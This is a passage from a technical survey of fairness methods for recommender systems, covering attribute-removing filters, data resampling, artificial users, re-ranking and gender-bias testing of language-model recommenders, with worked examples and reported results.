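Resheff and colleagues also argue that any meaningful recommender must reveal relevant user characteristics. Their proof shows only that predictions must carry information about gender if they remove more uncertainty about people's preferences than would remain after learning everyone's gender. Suppose half of users are women, and 60% of women and 40% of men like a film. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a random user likes it, and 0.97 bits remain once we know the user's gender. In this example, the proof applies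 only to a recommender that removes more than 97% of the uncertainty. No real recommender comes near that, so the proof doesn't rule out a useful one that reveals nothing about gender.

### Filters that users can choose

Bose and Hamilton give the example of a button that reads "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". Some users might press it, others might want the system to ignore their age, and many might not care. Training a separate recommender for each combination of attributes would be impractical, since ten attributes have 1,024 combinations.

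They instead train one filter per attribute. A filter is a small neural network that takes in a user's vector and returns a vector of the same length, with that attribute removed as far as possible. If a user wants to hide a set of attributes $S$, the system averages the outputs of the relevant filters:

$$p_u^{S} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} f_k(p_u).$$

At each training step, the system selects each attribute with a probability of one half and trains the filters against the adversaries for the selected attributes. In a test on 366,000 Reddit users with ten attributes, the filters worked almost as well on combinations of attributes that had never come up in training.

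On MovieLens, Bose and Hamilton froze the filtered vectors and trained a new classifier on them. With the filters for gender, age and occupation combined, the classifier's AUC for gender fell from 0.712 to 0.511. The RMSE of the predicted ratings rose from 0.865 to 1.01, or 17%, which is a large loss of accuracy. The average difference between predictions for women and men on the same film also fell sharply.

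Letting users choose which attributes to hide gives them less precise control than it appears to, because the attributes overlap. When Bose and Hamilton trained a model to hide only age, the AUC for predicting gender also fell, to 0.541. They also worry that the option could create a new gap between women and men if women chose it more often and the filtered recommendations were worse.

### Counterfactually fair recommendation

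Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, give user-chosen filters a causal justification. They call a recommender counterfactually fair if a user would get the same recommendations had her sensitive attributes been different. Formally, take a user whose sensitive attributes are $z$ and whose other features are $x$, and let $L(z')$ be the list she would get if her attributes were $z'$. The recommender is fair to her if

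$$\Pr\big[L(z') = \ell \mid x, z\big] = \Pr\big[L(z) = \ell \mid x, z\big]$$

whatever the list $\ell$ and the alternative value $z'$. The features in $x$ include only those that the sensitive attributes do not cause.

A woman's viewing history is not in $x$ because her gender may have influenced what she watched, so her history might also be different in the imagined world where she is a man. Li and colleagues trace the influence of gender through the history to the user vector, and then to the scores and the list. They block this influence at the user vector by making the vector independent of gender.

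Independence does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, though. Suppose that half of women and half of men are night owls, for reasons unrelated to gender, and a system recommends horror films only to female night owls and male early risers. Half of each gender sees horror films, so the recommendations are independent of gender. But each user would have received the opposite recommendation if their gender had been different. A trained filter is unlikely to behave this way, but an AUC of 0.5 doesn't rule it out.

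Li and colleagues compared averaged filters like Bose and Hamilton's with a separate filter for every combination of attributes, which means seven filters for three attributes. On MovieLens, separate filters for matrix factorisation with bias terms reduced the AUC for gender from 0.787 to 0.535, and for age from 0.840 to 0.560. NDCG for the top five fell from 0.496 to 0.478 with the gender filter and to 0.457 with the filter for gender, age and occupation together. Separate filters usually removed more information than averaged ones, and they preserved accuracy better when a user wanted to hide one attribute. Li and colleagues think that training the averaged filters together forces the gender filter to also remove some information about age.

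### What a user's films reveal

Even when a user's vector contains no gender information, the user's gender can still be predicted from the films they rated. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Learning Fair Representations for Recommendation* by treating users and films as a network in which each rating links a user to a film. For ordinary matrix factorisation on MovieLens, they predicted gender from the average vector of the films a user had rated with an AUC of 0.618, not far below the 0.662 from the user's own vector. Using the vectors one link further away, those of the other people who rated the same films, gave an AUC of only 0.510.

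Their method, FairGo, takes finished vectors from any recommender and passes both users and films through filters. It then summarises each user's neighbourhood as the average of the filtered film vectors $f_v$, weighted by the user's ratings $r_{uv}$:

$$s_u = \frac{\sum_v r_{uv}\,f_v}{\sum_v r_{uv}} .$$

If a woman gave a musical 5 stars and an action film 1 star, her summary is five parts musical to one part action film. The adversaries try to predict her gender from this summary as well as from her own filtered vector. The training objective is

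$$\max_{\text{filters}}\;\min_{\text{adversaries}}\; V_R - \lambda\,(V_N + V_S),$$

where $V_R$ is higher when the predicted ratings are more accurate, $V_N$ is higher when the adversaries can predict the attribute from the user's vector, and $V_S$ is higher when they can predict it from the summary. A more elaborate version uses another small network to combine the summaries of nearer and more distant neighbours.

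On MovieLens, FairGo reduced the AUC for predicting gender from user vectors to 0.504, but RMSE rose from 0.868 to 0.915. In the same test, penalising the difference between the groups' average predictions gave an AUC of 0.843, higher than with no penalty. Equalising average predictions can therefore leave user vectors that clearly reveal gender.

The leak through rated films matters more for privacy than for recommendations. FairGo predicts a rating from the user's filtered vector and the film's, so once the user's vector is free of gender, the summary can't otherwise affect the prediction. Someone with both a user's rating history and the film vectors could still infer the user's gender. Vassøy and Langseth note the overlap with privacy research, which also removes attributes from user representations, but to keep those attributes secret.

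### Recommending to new users

All of these methods learn a vector for each user during training. A variational autoencoder (VAE) can serve people who join later, because it requires only a list of the items a person has used. Its encoder compresses that list into a short latent vector, with some random noise, and its decoder turns the vector into a probability for every item. The system then recommends the most probable items that the person hasn't used yet.

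Vassøy, Langseth and Kille (2023), in *Providing Previously Unseen Users Fair Recommendations Using Variational Autoencoders*, split the latent vector into two parts. They train one part to predict gender and age, so that this information collects there, and penalise any statistical dependence between the two parts. The system then discards the part with the sensitive information and makes recommendations from the other, without needing to know a new user's gender.

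They tested the model on MovieLens users who were absent from the training data. For an ordinary VAE, the AUC was 0.80 for gender and 0.86 for age. The best split model reduced these to about 0.65 and 0.63, a much weaker result than the near-perfect scores of the earlier methods, and lowered NDCG by 11%. The split model that hid the attributes best was also the worst of the fairness models at giving the groups similar recommendations, an early sign that hiding attributes in user vectors might not make recommendations more equal.

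Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) investigated this much more thoroughly in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*. They include two models from their earlier work, VAERel and VAE2Adv, which change the VAE's input instead of its internal workings. They train classifiers to predict gender and age from the latent vector, then trace the classifiers' gradients back to the input to find which item to add or remove to hide the attribute best. The system makes that change and repeats the process until it reaches a set number of changes. For a woman with many musicals in her history, it might drop one and add an action film. She can see which items the system changed and how that affected her recommendations.

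VAE2Adv switches to a second set of classifiers after at most half of the changes. The first set may concentrate on a few very revealing items, and the second can detect weaker patterns once those items are gone.

### Hidden vectors and equal recommendations

Vassøy and colleagues compared how well classifiers could predict a user's group from the latent vector (representation AUC) and from the top 40 recommendations (recommendation AUC). They used MovieLens, where the smaller of their two age groups made up 23.6% of users, and tested only on users who were not in the training data.

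They calculated recommendation AUC in two ways. One used a neural network that read the ranked list. Most items appear in few lists, so the network could easily have learned accidental patterns. To reduce that risk, they first trained item vectors to predict which items the same people liked, then gave the network those vectors.

The other was a much simpler score, the demographic ratio. An item's ratio is the share of its recorded interactions that come from the smaller group, so a film with 300 viewers, 120 of them women, has a ratio of 0.4. Each user's score is the median ratio of the 40 items recommended to them. Suppose two women score 0.35 and 0.28, and three men score 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22. The woman scores higher in five of the six woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

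On MovieLens, recommendation AUC approached 0.5 for both gender and age when representation AUC was still about 0.6. The top 40 recommendations therefore contained almost no information about a user's group, while the latent vector still contained some. This may be because small differences between vectors are not enough to change the order of the items. Differences may also remain below the top 40. Removing more information from the vectors at that point would probably make recommendations less accurate without making the top 40 any more equal.

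Vassøy and colleagues also compared the input-changing models with VAEAfrl\*, which filters the latent vector through adversarial training. At the same representation AUC, the two approaches had different recommendation AUCs, so their recommendations differed by group to different degrees. Which approach looked better depended on the data. On synthetic data in which the groups' tastes were fairly similar, VAERel's recommendations revealed users' groups about as much as VAEAfrl\*'s did, even though VAERel's representation AUC was about 0.04 higher. On MovieLens, VAEAfrl\* looked better.

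The synthetic datasets varied in how much the groups' tastes overlapped, from not at all to completely. By default, each had 4,000 users, 4,000 items and a 30% minority, with a few very popular items and a few very active users, as in real data. For the same drop in representation AUC, replacing the ordinary VAE with VAERel lowered recommendation AUC more than increasing the overlap in tastes did. So optimising for neutral vectors makes recommendations more equal, but representation AUC is a poor predictor of how much more equal they become.

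The exact point at which recommendations stop revealing gender is less certain. The neural classifier often missed small differences between the groups, even where the simple demographic ratio still detected them. Vassøy and colleagues recommend trusting whichever method gives the higher AUC, but accept that a better classifier might find more. A recommendation AUC of 0.5 therefore means only that neither method detected a difference.

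### Why some papers report a perfect 0.5

Vassøy and colleagues' best models still had a representation AUC of about 0.6 on MovieLens, while other papers report values close to 0.5. They give two explanations for the difference.

Most papers test on users who were in the recommender's training data. During training, the adversary is trained on each user's actual gender, so the system can adjust that user's vector until it no longer reveals gender. This includes removing accidental patterns that apply only to the training users. The adjustment is valid for them but may not work for new users. Bose and Hamilton, Li and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all tested users whose vectors came from training. They held some users back from the final classifier, but not from the recommender.

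The final classifier may also be overfitted, having memorised its training users instead of learning a general pattern. It would then do no better than chance on other users, an AUC of 0.5, however much the vectors reveal. MovieLens has few users for training a large classifier, and Bose and Hamilton's had nine layers. Their classifier reached an AUC of 0.712 on unfiltered vectors, so it could detect a strong signal, but it may have missed a weak one.

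A system that serves only existing users could reasonably rely on results from users the model has already seen, but a service with a steady flow of new users needs a test on people it has never seen. An overfitted classifier is not useful in either case.

### Fair rules that fail fairness measures

Vassøy and colleagues also used two metrics that compare recommendations directly. One of them, the item ratio, measures whether each item is recommended to women and men in proportion to their numbers. If 30% of users are women but 50% of the people recommended an item are women, that item contributes 0.2. The score is the average over all items, and 0 is best.

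Kendall-Tau compares two rankings. Vassøy and colleagues ranked items by how often each group received them, then compared the two groups' top items. Their version of the score is 1 if the lists are identical and −1 if they have no items in common.

They applied these measures to two simple recommenders whose rules don't use gender. One recommends the most popular items the user hasn't used, and the other recommends unused items at random.

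| Recommender | Recommendation AUC | Item ratio | Kendall-Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | poor | very good | very good |
| Random | very good | good | worst possible (−1) |

The popularity recommender does badly on recommendation AUC because it skips items that people have already used. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men have seen a popular musical. If the system recommends it to everyone who hasn't seen it, 40% of women and 80% of men will get it. On synthetic data with partly overlapping tastes, this effect pushed the demographic-ratio AUC below 0.5, because each group tended to get the other group's favourites. An AUC of 0.4 reveals as much as one of 0.6, since an observer can reverse the prediction.

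This also qualifies Vassøy and colleagues' claim that representation AUC is always an upper limit on recommendation AUC. A list that depends only on the user's vector can't reveal more than the vector does, but removing items the user has already used makes the list depend on their history too. The popularity recommender has no user vector, but its lists still reveal something about gender.

The random recommender fails on Kendall-Tau because chance determines which items are recommended most in each group, so the two top lists have nothing in common. With 4,000 users, 4,000 items and 40 recommendations per user, each item is recommended about 40 times, about 12 times to the minority and 28 to the majority. Small numbers also limit how low the item ratio can go. If an item has only one recipient, the share of women among its recipients is either 0% or 100%, so it differs from the 30% target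 by at least 0.3 however fair the rule is.

A recommender that ignored gender completely would therefore not score perfectly on every measure. Vassøy and colleagues advise researchers who report representation AUC to also report measures of the recommendations. Reporting the scores of these two simple recommenders on the same data would help too, since a failure they share may come from the measure or the users' histories.

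### Removing real taste

The strongest argument against these methods is that sensitive attributes are often connected to what people really like. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, call the loss of information about these preferences over-fairness. Their example is a shopping site that recommends chopsticks to East Asian users, which few people would find offensive. A system that removes every trace of ethnicity would lose this useful cultural information along with any stereotypes.

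Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when groups have different tastes. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men love musicals. If a system's user vectors contain no information about gender, the system must recommend musicals to the same share of each group. At 30%, at least 30 women who love musicals miss out. At 60%, at least 30 men get musicals they don't want. At 45%, there are at least 15 mistakes in each group. The total number of mistakes is never below 30, however good the recommender is otherwise.

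Zhu and colleagues propose a model that gives each user two latent vectors, one for fair influences, such as culture or job skills, and one for unfair influences, such as stereotypes. The model learns the difference partly from items that some users have said would be unfair to recommend to them. It makes recommendations from the fair vector alone, and an adversary helps keep unfair information out of that vector.

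Removing only the unfair influences of the sensitive attribute is a better aim than removing all of them, but it depends on knowing which are unfair. Using data from LinkedIn, Zhu and colleagues counted a job advert as an unfair recommendation if the user had dismissed it. But people dismiss adverts for many other reasons, such as a long commute or low pay. Dismissals also can't reveal the problem in the Dutch case about Facebook's job adverts, because a woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic's job can't dismiss it.

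Bose and Hamilton's filters would suit a film service that makes independence from gender optional, since a woman who loves musicals could leave the filter off. The case for independence is stronger on a job site, where an operator could justify applying a filter to everyone. The operator should then check which jobs women and men see, since these may still differ even when gender is hard to predict from their vectors.

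## Changing the training data or the finished list

Fairness penalties and filters change how a recommender learns, which is impractical for a company that bought its software or can't afford to rebuild it. Such a company can still change the ratings that go into the system (pre-processing) or the recommendations that come out (post-processing).

### Resampling

The simplest change to the data is resampling, which gives each group equal representation in the training set. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues tried this in the 2018 study that measured accuracy gaps between demographic groups. The operator needs to know the gender of users in the training data, but not of the people who later receive recommendations.

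MovieLens 1M has about 2.5 men for every woman, so balancing it by removing men at random would discard about 60% of them and leave less data for predicting everyone's ratings. Copying women's records keeps all the ratings but adds no new information about what women like.

Resampling to equalize group sizes can also fail to reduce unfairness. Yao and Huang's simulation already had equal numbers of women and men, so resampling by gender would have changed nothing. The operator would have had to balance all four types of student, but real datasets don't label users by type.

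### Keeping fewer ratings per user

Companies also remove data to comply with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which require them to keep only the data they need. *Less Data, More Questions* (Bufi, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) tests how this principle, called data minimisation, affects gaps in recommendation quality between user groups.

They sampled 2,500 users from each of two public datasets, MovieLens 1M and Ambar, and cut the training records of 30% of them to between 1 and 100 ratings per user. They also varied which ratings they kept. These are the results on Ambar with seven ratings per user for LightGCN, a recommender that treats ratings as links in a network.

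| Ratings kept | Change in NDCG | Change in gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| The user's highest | −21% | −59% |
| Those for the most-rated items | −38% | −21% |
| Random | −61% | −6% |
| The user's lowest | −74% | +124% |

Gaps usually narrowed as accuracy fell, but much of this was levelling down. With one rating per user, the most extreme case, NDCG and the gap both fell by 99% because the recommendations were useless to everyone. Random selection cut the gap slightly and NDCG by much more, so the gap more than doubled relative to average NDCG. With 100 ratings per user, LightGCN lost at most 9% of its NDCG, and the gap moved by up to 11% in either direction.

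Bufi and colleagues don't specify how they grouped the users, so their results may not hold for groups based on gender or age. They do show that an operator who deletes data for privacy should check the recommendation accuracy for each group afterwards.

### Adding artificial users

An operator can also add data. In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2018), Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella proposed adding a few artificial users whose ratings make the predictions for real users fairer. They call these ratings antidote data because the technique comes from research on attackers who poison recommenders with fake accounts.

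Finding the right ratings is an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\tilde X}\; R(\hat X)\qquad\text{where}\qquad (P,\tilde P,Q)=\Theta(X,\tilde X),\quad \hat X=P^{\top}Q .$$

The inner level, $\Theta$, is ordinary matrix factorisation. It takes the real ratings $X$ and the artificial ratings $\tilde X$ and produces vectors for real users ($P$), artificial users ($\tilde P$) and items ($Q$). The outer level chooses the artificial ratings to minimise $R$, the unfairness of the predictions $\hat X$ for real users.

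1. Give the artificial users some starting ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the real and artificial ratings together.
3. Work out how a small change in each artificial rating would change the unfairness.
4. Move each artificial rating a small step in the direction that reduces unfairness, keeping it within the allowed range.
5. Return to step 2 until the ratings settle.

An artificial rating affects real users through the item's vector. If each vector is a single number and there is one artificial user, with vector $\tilde p$, then changing that user's rating $\tilde x_i$ of item $i$ moves the item's vector at the rate

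$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial \tilde x_i}\approx\frac{\tilde p}{\sum_u p_u^2+\tilde p^2+\lambda},$$

where the sum covers the real users who rated the item. Suppose four real users rated a film, all the vectors are 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. Raising the artificial rating by 3 stars moves the film's vector by 3/6 = 0.5. The prediction rises by half a star for anyone whose vector is 1, and falls by half a star for anyone whose vector is −1. This is how one rating can move two groups in opposite directions. If 400 people had rated the film, the same change would move its vector by less than 0.01, so artificial users have the most influence over items with few ratings.

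Rastegarpanah and colleagues tested the method on the 1,000 most active MovieLens users and the 1,000 most-rated films. About 36% of the user-film pairs in this subset have ratings, compared with 4.5% in the full dataset. To test group fairness, they grouped the films by genre but did not group the users. Adding five artificial users reduced the variance in error between genres by 60% on held-out ratings, and predictions improved for every genre.

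A second test, which tried to even out accuracy between individual users, was less successful. With 20 artificial users and random starting ratings, the full procedure worked well on the training ratings but made accuracy on held-out ratings slightly more unequal, probably because it overfitted the training data. A simpler method reduced the variance in accuracy by 26%. It calculates whether each of one artificial user's ratings should go up or down, sets each to the highest or lowest allowed value accordingly, and copies that user 20 times.

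Adding artificial users can also change recommendations a lot even when prediction error rises only slightly. In an experiment on making users' predicted ratings less polarised, adding 1% artificial users raised RMSE on the known ratings only from 0.80 to 0.83, but changed the top recommendation for 84% of real users.

*FairRoad* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds artificial users to narrow gaps between women and men, using four of Yao and Huang's measures. It adds the users one at a time, optimises each one's ratings, and keeps only the 200 or so highest. On data from the review site Yelp, adding 2% artificial users reduced value unfairness from 0.126 to 0.102 and hardly changed RMSE. In the same test, value unfairness was 0.117 with Rastegarpanah and colleagues' method and 0.123 with a fairness penalty in training.

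Reducing one measure of unfairness can increase another. Adding artificial users to the Yelp data reduced non-parity from 0.033 to 0.025 but raised value unfairness from 0.126 to 0.132. Yao and Huang's parity penalty also raised value unfairness on their simulated course data.

Fang and colleagues therefore developed a way to reduce two measures together. For each measure, they calculate the gradient $g$, the direction that increases it fastest, so that they can step the opposite way. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they remove from each the part that opposes the other:

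$$g_1' = g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2 .$$

With $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, the plain sum is (0, 1), and a small step against it does not reduce the first measure. The corrected gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and a small step against their sum reduces both measures. On simulated courses, targeting overestimation and non-parity raised non-parity from 0.041 to 0.052 without this correction, but reduced it to 0.035 with the correction.

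Artificial users require nothing extra when the system serves recommendations, but designing them takes all the ratings, detailed knowledge of the model, and real users' genders. Fang and colleagues had to infer gender on Yelp with an online tool, which classified 574 of 6,931 users as men and 742 as women. The artificial ratings can also go out of date as real ones arrive. Anyone who can create accounts can also add artificial users to do harm. Wang and Ge (2026) found in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* that manipulated data can widen the gap in recommendation quality between women and men.

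### Pruning the interaction graph

Recommenders like LightGCN use a network of users and items called an interaction graph. LightGCN builds each user's vector from the vectors of linked items and each item's vector from the vectors of linked users, and repeats this several times. This can spread information about gender along the links.

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation*, try to remove the links that contribute most to this. They compare an ordinary model with one that they are training to be fair. For each model, they calculate how far an item's score lies above or below the average score of all the items the user has already used. If the difference is $\Delta^{\text{ord}}$ in the ordinary model and $\Delta^{\text{fair}}$ in the fair one, the chance of keeping the link is

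$$\min\big(1,\; e^{\Delta^{\text{fair}}-\Delta^{\text{ord}}}\big).$$

If a musical scores 0.2 above a woman's average in the ordinary model and 0.1 below it in the fair model, the chance of keeping her link to the musical is $e^{-0.3}$, or 74%. Links that score at least as well in the fair model always stay. Xu and colleagues call the chance of keeping a link the probability of pruning, but their formula keeps a link when the random draw is 1.

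The full method also masks parts of the vectors and adds a training term that makes user vectors less dependent on gender, so it changes the model itself. Xu and colleagues measured how much the top-ten items recommended to women differ from those recommended to men, where 0 means no difference.

| Version, on MovieLens 1M | Difference between women's and men's lists | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LightGCN | 0.292 | 0.202 |
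| Full method | 0.118 | 0.214 |
| Without pruning | 0.125 | 0.214 |
| Without the training term | 0.246 | 0.216 |

Removing the training term loses most of the improvement, while removing the graph pruning barely changes it. The results are similar on Last.fm, and they are evidence for changing the training but only weak evidence for editing the graph.

Xu and colleagues also tested FDA, a 2023 method that adds made-up interactions on the assumption that the groups have similar tastes. On MovieLens, it reduced the difference between the lists only to 0.264 and lowered NDCG to 0.187. Both methods require the genders of the users in the training data.

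### Shifting predicted scores

Post-processing works on predictions the system has already made. In 2021, Ashokan and Haas proposed shifting predicted scores by a group's average error. If predictions for women have been 0.2 stars too low on average, the system adds 0.2 to each new prediction for a woman. The method needs past errors for each group and, unlike the methods above, the gender of every user it serves.

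A uniform shift can improve predicted ratings but, like the user bias $b_u$, can't change anyone's recommendation list. It may also have little to correct, because matrix factorisation with user biases already brings each user's average error on the training ratings, and therefore each group's, close to zero.

Calculating a separate shift for each item can change the order of a list, but it has the same weaknesses as Yao and Huang's penalties. A few women's ratings can determine the shift for every woman, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

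### Re-ranking the finished list

Re-ranking takes a longer list of candidates for each user and chooses which ones to show. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, choose lists for all users at once. Let $S_{ij}$ be the system's score for user $i$ and candidate $j$, and let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if the user gets that item and 0 otherwise. The re-ranker solves

$$\max_W \sum_{i}\sum_{j} W_{ij}S_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \left|\frac{1}{|Z_1|}\sum_{i\in Z_1} M(W_i)-\frac{1}{|Z_2|}\sum_{i\in Z_2} M(W_i)\right|\le\varepsilon,\quad \sum_j W_{ij}=K .$$

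It maximises total predicted relevance while giving each user exactly $K$ items and keeping the gap in list quality $M$ between groups $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ to at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose Ann is in one group and Ben is in the other. Each gets a list of two items chosen from three candidates, and quality is the share of the list that the user wants.

| User | Item | Score | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
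| Ann | A | 0.9 | yes |
| Ann | B | 0.8 | yes |
| Ann | C | 0.7 | no |
| Ben | D | 0.8 | no |
| Ben | E | 0.6 | yes |
| Ben | F | 0.4 | yes |

Without a cap, Ann gets A and B, with a quality of 1, and Ben gets D and E, with a quality of 0.5. The total score is 3.1 and the gap is 0.5. With a cap of 0.2, the re-ranker has two sensible options. It can replace D with F for Ben, which gives both users perfect lists but lowers the total to 2.7. Or it can replace B with C for Ann, which makes her list worse but lowers the total only to 3.0. It takes the second option because the formula rewards high predicted scores, regardless of whose list changes to close the gap.

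Li and colleagues tested the method on Amazon data for beauty products, groceries and health products. They grouped customers by activity, not by gender or age, and defined the advantaged group as the top 5% by number of interactions, total spending or most expensive purchase. The table shows NDCG for a neural recommender on groceries, with customers grouped by number of interactions.

| Customers | Before | After |
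|---|---|---|
| Most active 5% | 0.683 | 0.500 |
| Other 95% | 0.361 | 0.392 |
| All | 0.389 | 0.401 |

Overall quality rose because the gains went to the large majority of customers. But about 86% of the narrowing of the gap between the groups came from worse lists for active customers. They got nothing in return, and their loss did not in itself help the other customers.

The re-ranker needs every user's group and candidate scores when it runs. It also has to optimise all the lists together, which is hard enough that Li and colleagues used approximate solutions. The most awkward requirement is the "Wanted?" column. Rahmani and Dehghan (2022) point out in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* that the original method assumes the re-ranker has data on which items are relevant to each user. A live system doesn't have this data, and if it did, it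 could use it to give every user a perfect list.

### Re-ranking with other data and other groups

Rahmani and Dehghan reproduced the method without that assumption, estimating relevance from the training data. They tested six recommenders on eight datasets covering films, music, books, shopping, product opinions and places to visit. They grouped users in two ways, separating either the most active 5% or the 20% with the most popular items in their histories from everyone else.

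Across the 96 combinations, re-ranking narrowed the gap by an average of 42% and raised NDCG by an average of 4%. This suggests that Li and colleagues' gains did not come only from knowing the answers. But the results varied widely. The two Amazon datasets, which are closest to the original test, had the smallest improvements, and the gap narrowed more where users and items had more interactions on average.

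The choice of groups mattered just as much. The table shows the gap in NDCG before and after re-ranking. A positive number means the supposedly advantaged group had better lists.

| Dataset and recommender | Grouped by activity | Grouped by popular items |
|---|---|---|
| Epinions, most popular items | 0.028 → 0.008 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| Epinions, variational autoencoder | 0.038 → 0.003 | 0.020 → 0.008 |
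| Last.fm, Poisson factorisation | −0.012 → −0.012 | 0.014 → 0.000 |
| Last.fm, variational autoencoder | 0.010 → 0.010 | 0.031 → 0.001 |

Re-ranking by activity changed nothing for three of the six recommenders on Last.fm. With two of them, the most active users already had slightly worse lists than everyone else. With the third, an autoencoder, active users still got better lists, probably because the re-ranker can cap only the gap it estimates, and that estimate was already small.

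When Rahmani and Dehghan regrouped the same Last.fm users by popular items, the autoencoder's gap almost disappeared. The advantaged group's NDCG fell from 0.081 to 0.054, the other group's rose from 0.050 to 0.053, and the overall score dropped by 4%. A larger advantaged group's losses weigh more in the average, so the overall gain Li and colleagues found depends partly on the fact that they put only 5% of customers in that group.

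Rahmani and Dehghan recommend defining groups by several features at once, such as gender, age, race and activity, but neither of their own groupings was demographic. Activity is a poor substitute for demographic features. Older people on Last.fm are more likely to be light users, but many are not, so a cap on the gap between heavy and light users could still leave older people with worse lists at every level of use. To protect them, an operator has to apply the cap to age groups directly, which requires knowing each user's age whenever it re-ranks the lists.

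## Language models as recommenders

Most of the recommenders described so far learn from a table of users and items. A large language model (LLM), software trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can instead recommend from a written account of what someone has watched or bought. In Rampisela's music example, the model receives a text prompt containing a description of a 30-year-old man in Russia, a list of the artists he has played and how often, and a request for ten more artists.

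The model can do this without a table of other people's ratings because its training text already contains a lot about artists and their fans. But it writes its recommendations as text, so it can invent titles or stop too early. Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026), in *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, fine-tuned a Llama 3 model (trained it further) to recommend films, using film histories from MovieLens 1M. At first, 2% of the films it recommended were not in the catalogue, and almost none of its lists had exactly ten films. They then restricted the model's output so that after "Blade", for instance, it could write only continuations that lead to a title in the catalogue. This eliminated the invented titles, and training the model under the same restriction produced full lists of ten.

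### How gender gets into the recommendations

In matrix factorisation, gender can affect the recommendations only through the ratings. An LLM's prompt may state the user's gender or imply it with a name or pronoun. The model may also have learned stereotypes in pretraining, its training on general text. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists these sources of bias alongside the familiar skews in interaction data, and adds that the wording of the prompt and the order of the candidate items can matter.

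*CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) illustrates the problem with a fan of action films. Given only her history, a language model recommends *Mad Max: Fury Road* and *John Wick*. When she adds that she is a woman, it recommends *Little Women* and *Pride and Prejudice*. Her history hasn't changed, so the new list must come from what the model associates with women.

Leaving gender out of the prompt doesn't guarantee neutral results. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, found that commercial models choosing social media posts favoured some groups of authors even when given only the text, and that disclosing the authors' demographics changed little. The study concerns people who write posts, not those who receive recommendations, but a recipient's history can reveal gender in the same way.

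### The paired-prompt test

Researchers can test an LLM more directly than they can test matrix factorisation, because they can change one sentence in the prompt and see how the recommendations change. They write two prompts with the same history and request, add "The user is a woman" to one and "The user is a man" to the other, and compare the two lists of recommendations. In another version, they compare each list with the one from a prompt that doesn't mention gender.

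The simplest comparison is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Two lists of ten films with eight in common contain 12 distinct films, so their similarity is 8/12, or about 0.67. Other measures also consider the order of the items.

To get one number for unfairness, many studies use the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range (SNSR). If $\overline{\text{Sim}}(a)$ is the average similarity between the neutral list and the list for attribute value $a$, then

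$$\text{SNSR} = \max_a \overline{\text{Sim}}(a) - \min_a \overline{\text{Sim}}(a).$$

If the neutral lists have an average similarity of 0.82 to the men's lists and 0.67 to the women's, the SNSR is the difference, 0.15, which suggests that the model treats an unspecified user more like a man. A related score, SNSV, is the standard deviation of the same average similarities. Both scores miss changes that are equally large for each group. If mentioning either gender replaces almost the whole list, both similarities are close to zero, and so are the SNSR and SNSV.

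Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, avoid this by comparing the two groups' lists directly. Their benchmark, FairGap, tests six models whose weights anyone can download, on films, books and games. They measure how much a list shifts when one attribute changes, giving more weight to the top of the list. These are the averages over the six models, where 1 means the lists have nothing in common.

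| Items | Woman or man | In their 20s or 50s | Black or white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.453 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| Books (Goodreads) | 0.684 | 0.817 | 0.836 |
| Games (Steam) | 0.676 | 0.582 | 0.406 |

These are large shifts for a single sentence, though the scale is uncertain. The formula that Lu and colleagues give is

$$1-(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{10}p^{\,d-1}A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the share of the first $d$ items that the lists have in common and $p$ is 0.9. Two identical lists would then score 0.35 instead of 0, because the weights add up to only 0.65. Some of the reported shifts are as low as 0.07, so the actual calculation must have differed from the printed one.

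A more basic problem is that LLMs also react to changes in wording that have nothing to do with gender. When Goksu and colleagues rephrased the request and kept the history fixed, the lists had an average similarity of 0.75. When they added the user's gender, using a closely related version of the model, the similarity to the neutral list was 0.83. In this recommender, mentioning gender changed the list less than rephrasing did. A paired test that doesn't measure the effect of rephrasing will overstate how much of the change is due to gender.

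### When a different list is a better list

FaiRLLM, a 2023 benchmark that popularised the comparison with a neutral list, counts differences between the lists as signs of unfairness. Deldjoo and Di Noia object that a changed list may simply be better personalised. If a woman prefers the list she gets after mentioning her gender, the change does not seem to have wronged her. A list can also closely resemble the neutral one and still be unfair, if the few films that dropped out are the ones she would have liked.

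They therefore propose comparing both lists after removing every item that the user did not choose in the held-out data. This is an improvement, but it doesn't fully address the objection. Suppose the neutral list contains two films that a woman later watched, and the list for "woman" contains two others that she also watched. The lists serve her equally well, but their similarity after filtering is zero. Counting the good recommendations in each list would be a simpler and more direct measure.

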